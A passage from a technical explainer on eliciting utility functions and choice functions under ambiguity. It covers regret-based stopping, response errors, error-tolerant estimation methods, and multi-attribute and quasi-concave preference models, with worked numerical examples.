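| X or Y | 0 | 0.41 |

With a regret tolerance of 0.1, the analyst stops after three answers. If the analyst applies the same tolerance to the gap instead, the questions continue even after the respondent has chosen between X and Y, when further answers can't affect the decision. If the analyst had asked the direct question first, one answer would have been enough, even though u(0.1) could still have been anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

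Direct questions also work for a somewhat longer menu. If preferences are transitive, the analyst can find the best of 15 options with 14 comparisons by comparing the current winner with the next option each time. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common method for ranking alternatives, uses a complete table of comparisons, which would take 105. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a method intended to find the best alternative with fewer judgments. It updates the ranking after every answer and prioritizes missing comparisons that involve the current leader.

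Finding the exact best option is harder when the choices form a continuous range. Suppose the respondent has 30 dollars and can stake any part of it on a coin flip that pays back two and a half times the stake. In whole cents, there are 3,001 possible stakes and about 4.5 million pairs. If the respondent is risk-averse, expected utility has a single peak as the stake grows, so about 17 well-chosen comparisons would locate the best stake to the cent. But the last few would be between stakes one or two cents apart, which hardly anyone could compare reliably. If the respondent is instead dividing the money among five funds, there is no single line to search along. It makes more sense to learn the utility function from simple questions and stop when the regret is small, since almost identical portfolios have almost the same expected utility.

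### Diminishing returns and fatigue

Early answers usually help most, because each halving of a range removes only half as much as the one before. In Armbruster and Delage's simulations, most of the gain came in the first 10 to 20 answers. For Chen and colleagues' simulated investment adviser, the first 11 answers gave about 80% of the improvement that the maximum split achieved with 44.

However, this comparison probably understates the value of later answers. Each error is an average over nearly three and a half years in which the answers arrived one by one, so even the result for 44 answers includes early weeks when the adviser knew very little about the client.

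Progress can stall before the analyst has learned enough. With one version of the polyhedral method, the error was slightly larger after 44 answers than after 11, probably because of the questions. This method, like the random relative split, can produce many questions whose answers fail to rule out the highest function in the set. An analyst who stops because the last few answers changed nothing may therefore stop too early, so it is better to check the remaining regret or gap directly.

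Fatigue is a reason to stop that cannot be detected from the set of remaining utility functions. Chen and colleagues warn that asking too many questions may lower the quality of the answers, and cite Bradley and Daly (1994) on fatigue in stated-preference surveys. They do not say after how many questions this begins, and the number would depend on the questions. Twenty choices between a sure amount and a simple gamble are much less tiring than twenty choices between lotteries with eleven outcomes each. Fatigue is serious because it affects late answers, which add the least information but can still remove the true function from the set if even one is mistaken.

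One way to limit fatigue is to fix a short questionnaire in advance. *A Robo-Advisor System* (Chen and Liu, 2024) uses ratings from earlier users to select a set number of the most informative pairs from a list of lotteries. Another way is to spread the questions out, as the simulated adviser does. If the client doesn't answer, the adviser keeps the current utility function and repeats the question at the next visit.

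### Picking one representative function

Some reports and automated advisers need a single utility function. Choosing the curve halfway between the highest and lowest possible utilities at each amount may give a function outside the plausible set, because the upper bound is generally not concave.

Chen and colleagues therefore replace the upper bound with the function in the set that has the largest area under it, which they find with a standard type of convex optimization. They keep the lower bound because it is already in the set. The average of these two functions is increasing and concave and fits all the answers. It also minimizes the area between itself and whichever of the two is farther away.

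After three answers in the example, the smallest function passes through 0.55 at 10 dollars and 0.825 at 30 dollars, then rises in a straight line to 1. The largest rises at the maximum slope to 0.55 at 5.50 dollars, then more slowly to 1 at 14.50 dollars, and stays there. Their average is about 0.66 at 10 dollars and 0.91 at 30 dollars, compared with true values of 0.61 and 0.94.

That is a good estimate, but the recommendations based on it were wrong until the third answer:

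| Answers | Utility of X under the average function | Utility of Y under the average function | Better under the average function | Smaller largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.888 | Y | X |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.831 | Y | X |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.831 | X | X |

The respondent prefers X throughout. After one answer, the smallest function favors Y and the largest gives both options a utility of 1, so their average favors Y. The functions that favor X most are low at 10 dollars and high at 30, unlike either the smallest or the largest function. Chen and Liu calculate a pessimistic, an optimistic and a neutral function. In this case none of three such functions would have favored X, though an analyst might take agreement among them as a sign that the choice is settled.

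Chen and colleagues prove that every function in the set lies within 3r of the average, where r is half the area between the smallest and largest functions. After three answers, 3r is about 0.20. This gives little information about the utility of any particular amount. With L = 10, the Lipschitz bound alone guarantees that two functions never differ by 0.1 only if the area between them is below 0.001.

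The estimate can also get worse after a correct answer. Suppose the analyst keeps halving the range of u(0.1) and uses the midpoint as the estimate. After three questions the estimate is 0.606, very close to the true 0.613, but the next correct answer moves it to 0.634. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the distance from the representative function to the true one tended to fall but sometimes rose.

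A single utility function is convenient for calculating a portfolio. For a large decision, the analyst should still compute that portfolio's largest regret over the whole set of plausible utility functions, which requires no further questions.

### Checks before relying on the result

With midpoint questions, some utility function will always fit every answer, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the function reflects the respondent's preferences. The set always contains functions on both sides of the midpoint, so some remain whichever option the respondent chooses. A respondent who answered at random would also end up with a utility function that fits every answer, and with a recommendation based on it.

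The analyst therefore needs to ask some questions whose answers the set already predicts. After three answers in the example, u(0.5) is at least 0.875, so every function in the set gives 50 dollars for sure a higher expected utility than an 85% chance of 100. If the respondent takes the lottery, either an answer is mistaken or an assumption is false, and repeating the question can help to tell which. A 10% chance would be a useless test because almost everyone would take the 50 dollars. This kind of question would also have revealed the false assumption about the person saving for a train ticket, whose utility function was not concave.

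Held-back questions can also test a representative function, including questions on which functions in the set disagree. If the function predicts five out of five answers correctly, it is unlikely to have done so by luck, since coin tosses would match all five only once in 32 attempts. Four out of five is much weaker evidence, because coin tosses do at least that well about 19% of the time. After the test, the analyst can use the answers to narrow the set.

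The analyst should also repeat the calculation with other assumptions, using the same answers:

| Assumptions | Largest regret of X after one answer | Largest regret of X after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concave, L = 10 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Concave, L = 100 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Concave, L = 6 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Increasing only, L = 10 | 0.225 | 0.0625 |

After one answer, the case for X depends on assuming concavity. Without that assumption, X's largest regret rises to 0.225, the same as Y's. After three answers, the assumption no longer matters, because the respondent has answered questions about both 10 and 30 dollars. Raising L changes nothing, but lowering it to 6, below the true curve's slope of about 9.5 near zero, makes X appear best under every function. An analyst who had started with that value would have stopped asking with false certainty.

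Finally, the analyst should report a range along with the recommendation. In the example, the report would recommend the certain 30 dollars and state that this choice gives up at most the equivalent of a six-percentage-point chance of 100 dollars. It would add that the coin flip could be worth anything from about 11 to 55 dollars to the respondent. If the sure amount later changes to 20 dollars, the respondent can see from that range that their answers have not settled the new choice.

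## Handling mistaken and contradictory answers

The third question in the example offered 30 dollars for sure or an 82.5% chance of 100 dollars. The respondent prefers the 30 dollars, which has a utility of about 0.94 for them. Suppose they misread the question and choose the lottery. The analyst then records u(0.3) ≤ 0.825, which removes the true utility function from the ambiguity set. Later answers can't restore it because they can only remove functions.

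After this mistake the analyst recommends Y, the coin flip for 10 or 100 dollars, and reports a maximum regret of 0.05, but the respondent loses about 0.14 in utility. Because the utility curve is assumed to be concave, the error also affects the bounds at other amounts. The utility of 10 dollars is at least 0.55, so capping the utility of 30 dollars at 0.825 also caps the utility of 40 dollars at 0.9625, which excludes the true value of 0.978.

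Later adaptive questions then rely on the mistaken answer. If the analyst returns to the 30 dollars, each new midpoint lies between 0.65 and 0.825. The respondent truthfully takes the sure amount every time, so the estimate of u(0.3) rises toward 0.825 but cannot pass it. These answers are consistent with one another, and the only sign of the error is that they are all the same. If the true value were equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, five sure choices in a row would occur about once in 32 times, so a long run of identical answers is a good reason to repeat the question that set the 0.825 limit.

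### Contradictions and hidden errors

An error shows up when no utility function fits all the answers, which leaves the linear program with no solution. Suppose a respondent chooses 10 dollars over a 55% chance of 100 dollars, but later chooses a 50% chance of 100 dollars over the 10 dollars. The first answer requires u(0.1) ≥ 0.55, and the second requires u(0.1) ≤ 0.5.

Some contradictions also depend on an assumption, such as concavity. If the respondent prefers 10 dollars to a 55% chance of 100 dollars, concavity implies that u(0.5) is at least 0.75. If they then prefer a 70% chance of 100 dollars to 50 dollars, u(0.5) can be at most 0.7, so the answers conflict. Many solvers can list a small group of constraints that cannot all hold, so the analyst knows which questions to repeat before dropping the assumption.

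The linear program remains feasible when someone answers the same question in opposite ways. The two answers give u(0.1) ≥ 0.55 and u(0.1) ≤ 0.55, so the analyst concludes that u(0.1) is exactly 0.55. That is correct if the respondent is indifferent and chose differently for no particular reason. But the respondent in the example has u(0.1) ≈ 0.61, so one answer was a mistake and the inferred value is wrong. The analyst therefore needs to compare repeated answers directly to detect the contradiction.

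Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, designed an experiment to separate indifference from error. They showed 308 people each of 15 menus of lotteries five times, and let them avoid or put off a choice at a small expected cost. They examined whether people learned to choose more consistently or behaved as if they found some of the lotteries equally good.

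### How often people repeat their choices

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, state that people's risky choices are about 75–85% consistent on average. Their source is Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, which describes an experiment where subjects made the same set of choices five times, in a new random order each time. The noise faded with repetition for some subjects but stayed high for others.

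*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) gives the mean consistency in Hey's experiment as 89.8%, somewhat above the 75–85% range. That figure covers only consecutive rounds, and choices match less often over longer gaps, which may partly explain the difference.

Spicer and colleagues also ran their own version, in which 166 people chose between the same 50 pairs of gambles four times, with outcomes between −£1 and £5, and were paid for one randomly selected choice. Three of the pairs contained an obviously better gamble, and the researchers excluded 11 people who missed it too often. Among the rest, two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. Matches were more common when the gambles differed more in average payoff. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference, so the inconsistency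 seems to come from the respondents rather than from the preceding questions.

A simple model converts a match rate into an error rate. If a respondent errs independently with probability e on each answer, two answers to the same question match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 80.7% then implies an error rate of about 11%, and the range of 75–85% implies 8–15%. At 11%, a respondent makes at least one mistake in ten questions about two times out of three, so the answers would usually rule out the true utility function before the questionnaire ended.

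Repeating each question three times and keeping the majority answer would cut the error rate from 11% to about 3% if the errors were independent, but it triples the length of the questionnaire. The errors may not be independent, because respondents may remember their earlier answers. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, choices became more consistent over time without moving any closer to expected value or expected utility. People increasingly followed simple rules of thumb instead, so the consistency of their later answers was poor evidence that they had expressed a utility function more accurately.

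Better wording may not help much either. The trade publication PPC Land describes four randomized experiments that compared old and improved versions of survey questions, and none found a statistically detectable change in how stable the answers were.

### Loosening the constraints

An analyst who expects mistakes can weaken the inequalities so that the true function is more likely to survive. Let Wₖ be the option that the respondent chose in question k, and Yₖ the one they rejected. With a margin sₖ ≥ 0 for each answer, the constraint becomes

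E[u(Wₖ)] ≥ E[u(Yₖ)] − sₖ, with s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ Γ.

The budget Γ limits the total error across all answers, whether the error is in one answer or spread over several. The problem remains linear, and a linear program can also find the smallest budget for which some utility function fits the answers.

For the two contradictory answers about 10 dollars, the constraints are u(0.1) ≥ 0.55 − s₁ and u(0.1) ≤ 0.5 + s₂. Together they require s₁ + s₂ ≥ 0.05. If s₁ + s₂ can be at most Γ = 0.05, u(0.1) can be anything from 0.50 to 0.55, since the smallest possible s₁ + s₂ is exactly 0.05 for every value in that range.

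The smallest budget may not be enough, because it measures how much the answers conflict with each other, which can be much less than their distance from the truth. The respondent's true u(0.1) is about 0.61, so the choice of the 50% chance was wrong by about 0.11, and the set includes the true function again only when Γ is at least that large. If the respondent had made the same mistake but no other answer had contradicted it, the smallest budget would have been zero.

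A second approach assumes that the respondent misjudged the outcomes. Suppose they may have misread any sure amount by up to one dollar. Taking 10 dollars over the 55% chance now implies only that u(0.11) ≥ 0.55, and concavity then gives u(0.1) ≥ 0.55 × 10/11 = 0.50. The contradiction disappears, because someone with u(0.1) = 0.5 could have given both answers. If both options are lotteries, the analyst raises every outcome of the chosen one by the largest plausible misreading and lowers every outcome of the rejected one by the same amount, which still gives a linear constraint.

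This allowance is larger where the curve is steeper. Misreading an amount by one dollar lowers a bound of 0.55 at 10 dollars by 0.05, but it lowers a bound of 0.75 at 50 dollars by only about 0.015. By contrast, someone who mistakes a 55% chance of the best outcome for a 50% chance makes an error of exactly 0.05 in utility, whatever the sure amount is, so an ordinary margin covers it.

Neither method suits a respondent who presses the wrong key, since that error can be of any size. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) dealt with such errors in their work on adaptive questionnaires. As Wei and colleagues describe it, they gave past answers binary "flip" variables, so that new questions stay informative even when a limited number of the old answers are inconsistent. For a utility curve, the same idea needs a variable zₖ for each answer, equal to 1 if the answer is reversed and 0 otherwise:

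E[u(Wₖ)] − E[u(Yₖ)] ≥ −zₖ and E[u(Yₖ)] − E[u(Wₖ)] ≥ −(1 − zₖ).

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two utilities is never below −1. When zₖ = 0, the first inequality is the original answer and the second is always true. When zₖ = 1, the first is always true and the second takes effect. A final constraint limits the sum of the zₖ to some share of the number of answers.

In the example with two contradictory answers, reversing one answer is enough to remove the contradiction. If the first answer was wrong, u(0.1) is between 0.10 and 0.50, and if the second was wrong, it is between 0.55 and 1. The smallest margin had left exactly the values between these two ranges, from 0.50 to 0.55. The methods disagree because using a margin assumes two small misjudgments of a value near 0.5, while reversing an answer assumes that one answer gives no information about the value.

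A set of plausible utility functions is harder to work with when it is in two pieces. With 20 answers and up to four reversals, there are 6,196 possible patterns of errors, each with its own linear program. Integer programming can search the patterns without solving every linear program, but it is not guaranteed to be fast.

The limit on reversals should be based on evidence of how often people answer wrongly, rather than on the smallest number that removes the contradiction. If each answer independently has an 11% chance of being wrong, a limit of two reversals in 20 answers keeps the true utility function about 63% of the time, while a limit of four keeps it about 94% of the time.

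### Giving every answer a probability

The methods above treat a utility function as either possible or impossible. A probabilistic model instead makes some functions less likely after each answer. In the version that Chen and Liu use, the respondent judges each lottery by its expected utility plus a random error, and picks whichever total is higher. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails. This leads to the logit model of choice:

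P(W chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ)), where d = E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)].

The scale σ measures how noisy the respondent's answers are. They choose W 73% of the time when it is better by σ and 95% of the time when it is better by 3σ. With σ = 0.05, the respondent in the example would answer the first question correctly 78% of the time and the question about 30 dollars 91% of the time.

The model predicts most mistakes when the options are nearly equal, which agrees with the finding that choices match more often when average payoffs are further apart. It handles careless slips badly. With σ = 0.05, this respondent would take a 55% chance of 100 dollars over a certain 50 dollars about once in 7,000 times. If they choose it by pressing the wrong key, the model can fit the answer only with a very different utility function or a much larger σ.

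In this model, however, questions near indifference are also the most informative. The information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is highest when both answers are equally likely. Midpoint questions can therefore still be sensible for an analyst who expects mistakes, as long as no single answer permanently rules out a utility function.

### Maximum likelihood with a known shape

The likelihood of a utility function is the probability that a respondent with that function would give all the observed answers. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the function and the σ that make this probability highest. Chen and Liu's version requires only that the function be increasing and concave, with a Lipschitz bound, and doesn't assume a formula for it.

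As in the error-free case, the answers depend only on utilities at the outcomes that appear in the questions. Because the unknown utilities are divided by the unknown σ, Chen and Liu solve for the ratios u(yⱼ)/σ. The ratio at the best outcome is 1/σ, since u(1) = 1, and the shape constraints remain linear. The logarithm of the likelihood is a concave function of these ratios, so a standard solver finds its maximum. Dividing every ratio by 1/σ then recovers the utilities.

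With few answers, the estimate can be extreme. After the first answer in the example, the function that makes the answer most probable has u(0.1) = 1, as though 10 dollars were worth as much as 100. Two contradictory answers lead to a different failure. Chen and Liu prove that the estimated σ is infinite, which means that the model treats the answers as coin tosses, exactly when no permitted function gives the chosen options a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. For the contradictory answers about 10 dollars, the total advantage is

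(u(0.1) − 0.55) + (0.5 − u(0.1)) = −0.05,

whatever u(0.1) is. If these were the only answers, the method would learn nothing about the curve. At the other extreme, when one function fits every answer, the likelihood usually keeps rising as σ shrinks. The estimate of σ is then just the minimum that the analyst has allowed, and a respondent who made undetected errors looks perfectly reliable.

Chen and Liu's theory applies to large numbers of answers. Let K be the number of answers and N the number of different outcomes in the questions. If the questions are varied enough to identify every ratio, the error at those outcomes shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), so halving it takes four times as many answers. To learn the whole curve, the analyst must also keep adding outcomes, because the gaps between them add an error of about 1/N. The total error is smallest when N is near the cube root of K,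 and halving it then takes about eight times as many answers. Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds, each with enough varied questions to cover the current outcomes plus one question that introduces a new outcome. Starting from three outcomes, ten such rounds take 75 questions and use 12 outcomes.

The bounds are far too loose for an analyst to use in deciding when to stop. They contain the factor 2 + 2e^(2c), where c is the largest value allowed for 1/σ. Chen and Liu set c = 100 in their tests, which makes this factor greater than 10⁸⁷. The guarantee would become useful only after more than 10¹⁷⁰ answers.

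The tests used a simulated respondent with an exponential utility function, and each result was averaged over 30 runs. With 50 outcomes and up to 5,000 answers, the errors shrank faster when the estimate had to be increasing and concave. Dropping the Lipschitz bound made little difference. Estimating σ worked better than fixing it at a wrong value, because with a wrong value the errors barely shrank as answers were added. In another test with 200 outcomes, the largest error in the ratios after 1,000 answers was 0.154 when the questions were varied enough to identify every ratio and 0.236 when they were not.

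These comparisons are informative, but the estimates are inaccurate. The simulated respondent had σ = 10, although utilities only run from 0 to 1. Such a person would choose correctly just 52.5% of the time, even between the best and worst outcomes. The true ratios all lie between 0 and 0.1, so setting every ratio to zero would have given a smaller maximum error than the better estimate did after 1,000 answers. A person who errs 11% of the time when the options differ by 0.1 in utility would have a σ of about 0.05, so the tests don't show how many questions that person would have to answer.

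The model also assumes that errors are independent and identically distributed across lotteries, and that σ and the utility function stay constant during the questionnaire. But σ changes as respondents tire, and a complicated lottery is probably easier to misjudge than a sure amount. Chen and Liu acknowledge that the estimate may lose efficiency if the error model is wrong. Systematic departures from expected utility are a separate problem because collecting more answers does not average them out.

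Chen and Liu call the portfolio that maximizes the estimated utility robust to both response error and estimation error. It is robust to response error because the model adds the same distribution of errors to every portfolio, which does not change their ranking. Its robustness to estimation error covers only utility functions that agree with the estimate at every outcome in the questions. Connecting the estimated values at those outcomes with straight lines gives the lowest such function, so the portfolio is also the best in the worst case over that group. It is not protected against errors in the estimated values themselves, which are the larger problem when answers are noisy.

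### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each candidate function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed answer under that function, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that u(0.1) can only be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, that all four values are initially equally likely, and that the logit model holds with σ = 0.05. The table shows the effect of the contradictory answers.

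| u(0.1) | At the start | After taking 10 dollars over a 55% chance | After then taking a 50% chance over 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 48% | 6% |

The mistaken second answer makes 0.5 the most likely value, but 0.6, which is closest to the truth, still has a probability of 31%. If the respondent then takes 10 dollars over a 52.5% chance, 0.6 becomes the most likely value, with a probability of 50%. The analyst has to ask more questions after a mistake, but the mistake doesn't permanently rule out the true function.

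Market researchers also use Bayesian methods to choose the questions. A common criterion, according to Wei and colleagues, is to pick the question expected to shrink the region of probable weights the most, as measured by a quantity related to the region's volume. They contrast these methods with polyhedral ones, which assume that answers contain no errors.

The Bayesian approach is harder to apply to utility curves. Chen and Liu note that most Bayesian work covers only a limited number of outcomes, because computing probabilities over whole functions is difficult. A candidate function with a starting probability of zero also stays at zero, so a careless choice of starting probabilities can exclude the true function, just as a wrong answer does in the method that assumes error-free answers.

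### What an error allowance costs

The next table compares each method's result for u(0.1) given the same two contradictory answers. For the logit model, with σ fixed at 0.05, the table includes every value that makes the answers at least a tenth as probable as the best-fitting value does.

| Method | Values of u(0.1) that remain | Includes the true 0.61? |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for errors | None | No |
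| Total margin of 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.55 | No |
| Total margin of 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.65 | Yes |
| Sure amounts misread by up to one dollar | 0.50 to 0.56 | No |
| One reversed answer | 0.10 to 0.50, or 0.55 to 1 | Yes |
| Logit model | 0.34 to 0.71 | Yes |

A margin or a limit on reversals gives a firm guarantee only if the respondent's errors stay within it, which the analyst can't confirm from the answers. Maximum likelihood becomes accurate with many answers if its error model is right, but it guarantees little after ten. Bayesian updating gives usable probabilities from the first answer, but their accuracy depends on the starting probabilities and the error model. Chen and Liu suggest combining the traditions by taking all functions with nearly the highest likelihood as an ambiguity set. The analyst could then apply a worst-case rule to that set, much as the last row of the table does for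 a single amount.

Allowing for errors widens the set of plausible utility functions even when the respondent has made none. After the three correct answers in the example, the largest regret for the certain 30 dollars was 0.0625. A total margin of 0.05 raises this to 0.08, and a margin of 0.10 raises it to about 0.098. Allowing for one reversed answer raises it to 0.125, its value before the third question, because the third answer might be the reversed one.

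Repeating that one question would restore the guarantee. If the respondent again takes the 30 dollars over the 82.5% chance, a single reversal can no longer push u(0.3) below 0.825, and the largest regret returns to 0.0625. An analyst with time for only a few extra questions should therefore repeat the ones whose answers the recommendation depends on, preferably after some time has passed.

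## Preferences over several attributes and more general choice functions

Every outcome in the example so far has been an amount of money, but many decisions have outcomes with several attributes. A city that redesigns a road junction, for instance, cares about cost, safety and delay. Its utility function has three inputs instead of one: dollars saved, accidents prevented and minutes saved per trip. (Measuring each attribute so that more is better keeps the function increasing.)

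### Why several attributes need more answers

The easiest case is an additive utility function, u(x, y, z) = κ₁u₁(x) + κ₂u₂(y) + κ₃u₃(z), which has a separate curve and a weight for each attribute. If the curves are straight lines, it becomes the weighted sum that market researchers designed polyhedral questions for. In an additive function, the value of saving two minutes doesn't depend on how safe the junction is. But a city may care a lot about saving two minutes when the junction is safe, and hardly at all while people die there every year.

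One question can test for this. The analyst rescales two attributes to run from 0 to 1 and offers a choice between these lotteries:

- an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1), so that both attributes turn out badly or both turn out well
- an even chance of (0, 1) or (1, 0), so that one attribute turns out well and the other badly

In both lotteries, each attribute has a 50% chance of being at its best level, so every additive utility function gives them the same expected utility. A respondent who clearly prefers one of them does not have an additive utility function.

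Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, list an older alternative, Keeney's multiplicative form. For two attributes it is

u(x, y) = κ₁u₁(x) + κ₂u₂(y) + K·κ₁κ₂·u₁(x)·u₂(y).

A negative K makes a gain in one attribute less valuable when the other is high, and a positive K makes it more valuable. But this single number has to describe the interaction at every level of both attributes, so the analyst again has to assume that the formula is right.

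Without a formula, the number of utilities to bound grows quickly with the number of attributes. Eleven levels of one attribute give 11 utilities, while eleven levels each of two attributes give 121 and of three give 1,331. Each answer also covers less of the range. If the respondent reveals that the midpoint has a utility of at least 0.6, the same bound holds for the whole upper half of the range with one attribute, but with three it holds only for the eighth of the range that is at least as good on every attribute. It doesn't extend to a junction that is safer but slower than the one in the question, which could be better or worse.

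### A utility surface made of triangles

Wu and colleagues study utility functions of two attributes without assuming that they are additive. Instead of concavity, they assume that the respondent never prefers the lottery in which both attributes turn out badly or both turn out well. For any levels x₀ < x₁ and y₀ < y₁, this means

u(x₀, y₁) + u(x₁, y₀) ≥ u(x₀, y₀) + u(x₁, y₁).

They call this multivariate risk aversion. It implies that a gain in one attribute is worth no more when the other attribute is high than when it is low.

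The assumption suits attributes that can replace each other, but not attributes that make each other more valuable. For example, a patient who values treatments by quality-adjusted life years assigns 10 to both ten years in full health and twenty years at half quality, so an even chance of one or the other is worth 10. An even chance of twenty years in full health (20) or ten years at half quality (5) is worth 12.5 on average. The patient therefore prefers the second lottery, which the assumption does not allow. An analyst who adopted the assumption as a mild form of caution would rule out a standard measure of health.

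Even when the assumption holds, the utility function need not be concave. Suppose a hospital wants at least one of two independent generators to start in a power cut, and x and y are their probabilities of starting. Then u(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which satisfies the inequality. One perfect generator and one useless one have a utility of 1, while two generators that each start half the time have a utility of 0.75. A concave function would have to give the second pair at least 1, because (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have a utility of 1.

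Without concavity, the analyst can't use the exact method that worked for money. Wu and colleagues instead lay a grid over the possible outcomes, cut each cell along a diagonal into two triangles, and approximate the utility function u as linear on each triangle. The utility of any outcome is a weighted average of the utilities at the three corners of its triangle. Ten intervals per attribute give 200 triangles and 121 grid points. The normalization fixes the utilities at two of these points, leaving 119 unknown. Each answer still gives a linear inequality, and so does multivariate risk aversion in each of the 100 cells.

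The generators show how large the error can be. If the grid has only one cell, a cut from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the center a utility of 0.5, the average of those two corners. A cut along the other diagonal gives it a utility of 1. The true value is 0.75, so both are off by 0.25. With ten intervals per attribute, the largest error falls to 0.0025.

Wu and colleagues derive error bounds for the ambiguity set, the best worst-case value and the resulting decision. As with one attribute, a Lipschitz bound also limits the error in the utility itself. If L applies to each attribute and the grid lines are a distance h apart, the error is at most 2Lh. For the generators, L = 1 and h = 0.1 give a bound of 0.2, which is 80 times the actual error. If the grid contains every outcome from the questions, the triangulated surfaces are only part of the ambiguity set, so the worst-case utility calculated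 from them can be too high but not too low. A cautious analyst would therefore subtract the error bound from the result.

For a given option, a linear program finds the lowest expected utility. Choosing among many options is harder because the triangle that contains each payoff depends on the decision. Wu and colleagues either search over decisions, solving a linear program for each one, or add yes-or-no variables that locate the triangles and solve a single larger problem. In their tests, both approaches gave the same results, but the search was much faster. The larger problem could also be solved for three attributes, though slowly.

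### Choice functions

All these methods still assume expected utility. Haskell and colleagues drop it and work with a choice function ρ, which gives each uncertain option a number directly. They describe an option by its payoff on every attribute in every scenario, so an option with four attributes and three scenarios is a list of 12 numbers. They require three properties of ρ:

- It is increasing. An option that pays at least as much on every attribute in every scenario has at least as high a value.
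- It is quasi-concave, which means that ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ min{ρ(X), ρ(Y)} for every λ between 0 and 1.
- It has a Lipschitz bound L.

The mixture λX + (1 − λ)Y combines payoffs, like putting half of one's savings into each of two funds. The independence axiom of expected utility concerns a different kind of mixture, in which chance decides whether the person gets X or Y. A choice function doesn't have to satisfy that axiom. In *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) point out that some quasi-concave choice functions can account for the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that no utility function can explain. Expected utility with a concave u is also a quasi-concave choice function, so the new set includes the risk-averse respondents from the earlier sections.

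In the junction example, let (4, 0) be a design that prevents four accidents a year and saves no time, and (0, 4) one that prevents no accidents and saves four minutes per trip. Suppose both are worth at least v to the city. Quasi-concavity then implies that every point on the line segment between them, including the midpoint (2, 2), is also worth at least v. Because ρ is increasing, the same is true of every design on or above the segment, which here means every design whose accidents prevented and minutes saved add up to at least 4.

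The value v can come from a comparison. If the city prefers both (4, 0) and (0, 4) to its current plan, then (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 2) are all at least as good as the current plan, so the analyst doesn't have to ask about them. Concavity would imply more than quasi-concavity does. If (4, 0) were worth 3 and (0, 4) were worth 5, a concave function would have to give (2, 2) at least 4, while a quasi-concave one would only have to give it at least 3.

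Quasi-concavity can also be false. The hospital with two generators violates it, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worth 1 but (0.5, 0.5) is worth only 0.75. Someone who would enjoy four days in Rome or four days in Tokyo may likewise prefer either trip to one with two days in each city. The analyst can test the assumption by asking whether the respondent prefers a mixture to the worse of the two options it combines.

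Wu, Haskell and colleagues motivate the wider class with a customer who compares mobile phones on nine features. The customer's choice function gives two phones values of 1.980 and 1.970, but a fitted power utility function reverses their order, with values of 1.723 and 1.724. The researchers conclude that expected utility with a fitted formula fails when only a quasi-concave choice function can represent the customer. But this customer's choice function is the certainty equivalent of a weighted sum of the features, and a certainty equivalent ranks phones exactly as expected utility does. The example therefore shows the danger of a wrong formula rather than a failure of expected utility.

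### The robust choice function

If the respondent prefers option W to option Y, every choice function in the ambiguity set must satisfy ρ(W) ≥ ρ(Y). Haskell and colleagues also set ρ(0) = 0, where 0 is the option that pays nothing on any attribute. The robust choice function ψ then gives each option the lowest value that any function in the set gives it:

ψ(X) = inf ρ(X), over all ρ in the ambiguity set.

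The analyst recommends the option with the highest ψ. An alternative version uses the lowest value of ρ(X) − ρ(B), the advantage of X over a benchmark B.

The robust choice function ψ is increasing and quasi-concave, and it agrees with every answer. It is quasi-concave because every ρ in the set gives a mixture of X and Z a value of at least the smaller of ρ(X) and ρ(Z), which is at least the smaller of ψ(X) and ψ(Z). The size of L, which mattered for utility curves, doesn't affect the ranking. Only one value of ρ is fixed, so doubling L doubles every value of ψ. Without any limit, however, the analyst could take a function that gives an option a negative value and multiply it by an arbitrarily large number, so the option's lowest value would be minus infinity.

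### Why one linear program is not enough

For concave functions, a linear program can search the whole ambiguity set because the average of two concave functions is concave. The average of two quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave. Suppose one city official cares only about accidents and sees no benefit until a design prevents more than two, so f(x, y) = max(x − 2, 0). Another cares only about time and has g(x, y) = max(y − 2, 0). Both functions are quasi-concave, but their average is not.

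| | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of f and g | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both f and g are quasi-concave, since neither gives (2, 2) less than the worse of the other two designs. Their average is not quasi-concave, because it gives (4, 0) and (0, 4) a value of 1 but (2, 2) a value of 0. If a linear program permits two solutions, it also permits their average, so no set of linear constraints on the values of ρ can allow both f and g while excluding their average. The fact that an average of quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave also complicates choice functions for groups.

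### Hockey sticks

At any point, a concave function has a plane that touches it there and never falls below it. A quasi-concave function can curve upward, and a plane that touches it may then cut through it. Haskell and colleagues therefore use functions of the form

h(x) = max(⟨a, x⟩ + b, c), where ⟨a, x⟩ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

They call these functions hockey sticks because each is flat at height c and then rises in a straight slope. They prove that every quasi-concave function with a Lipschitz bound can be formed by taking the lowest value at each point across a family of hockey sticks, and that doing this with any such family gives a quasi-concave function.

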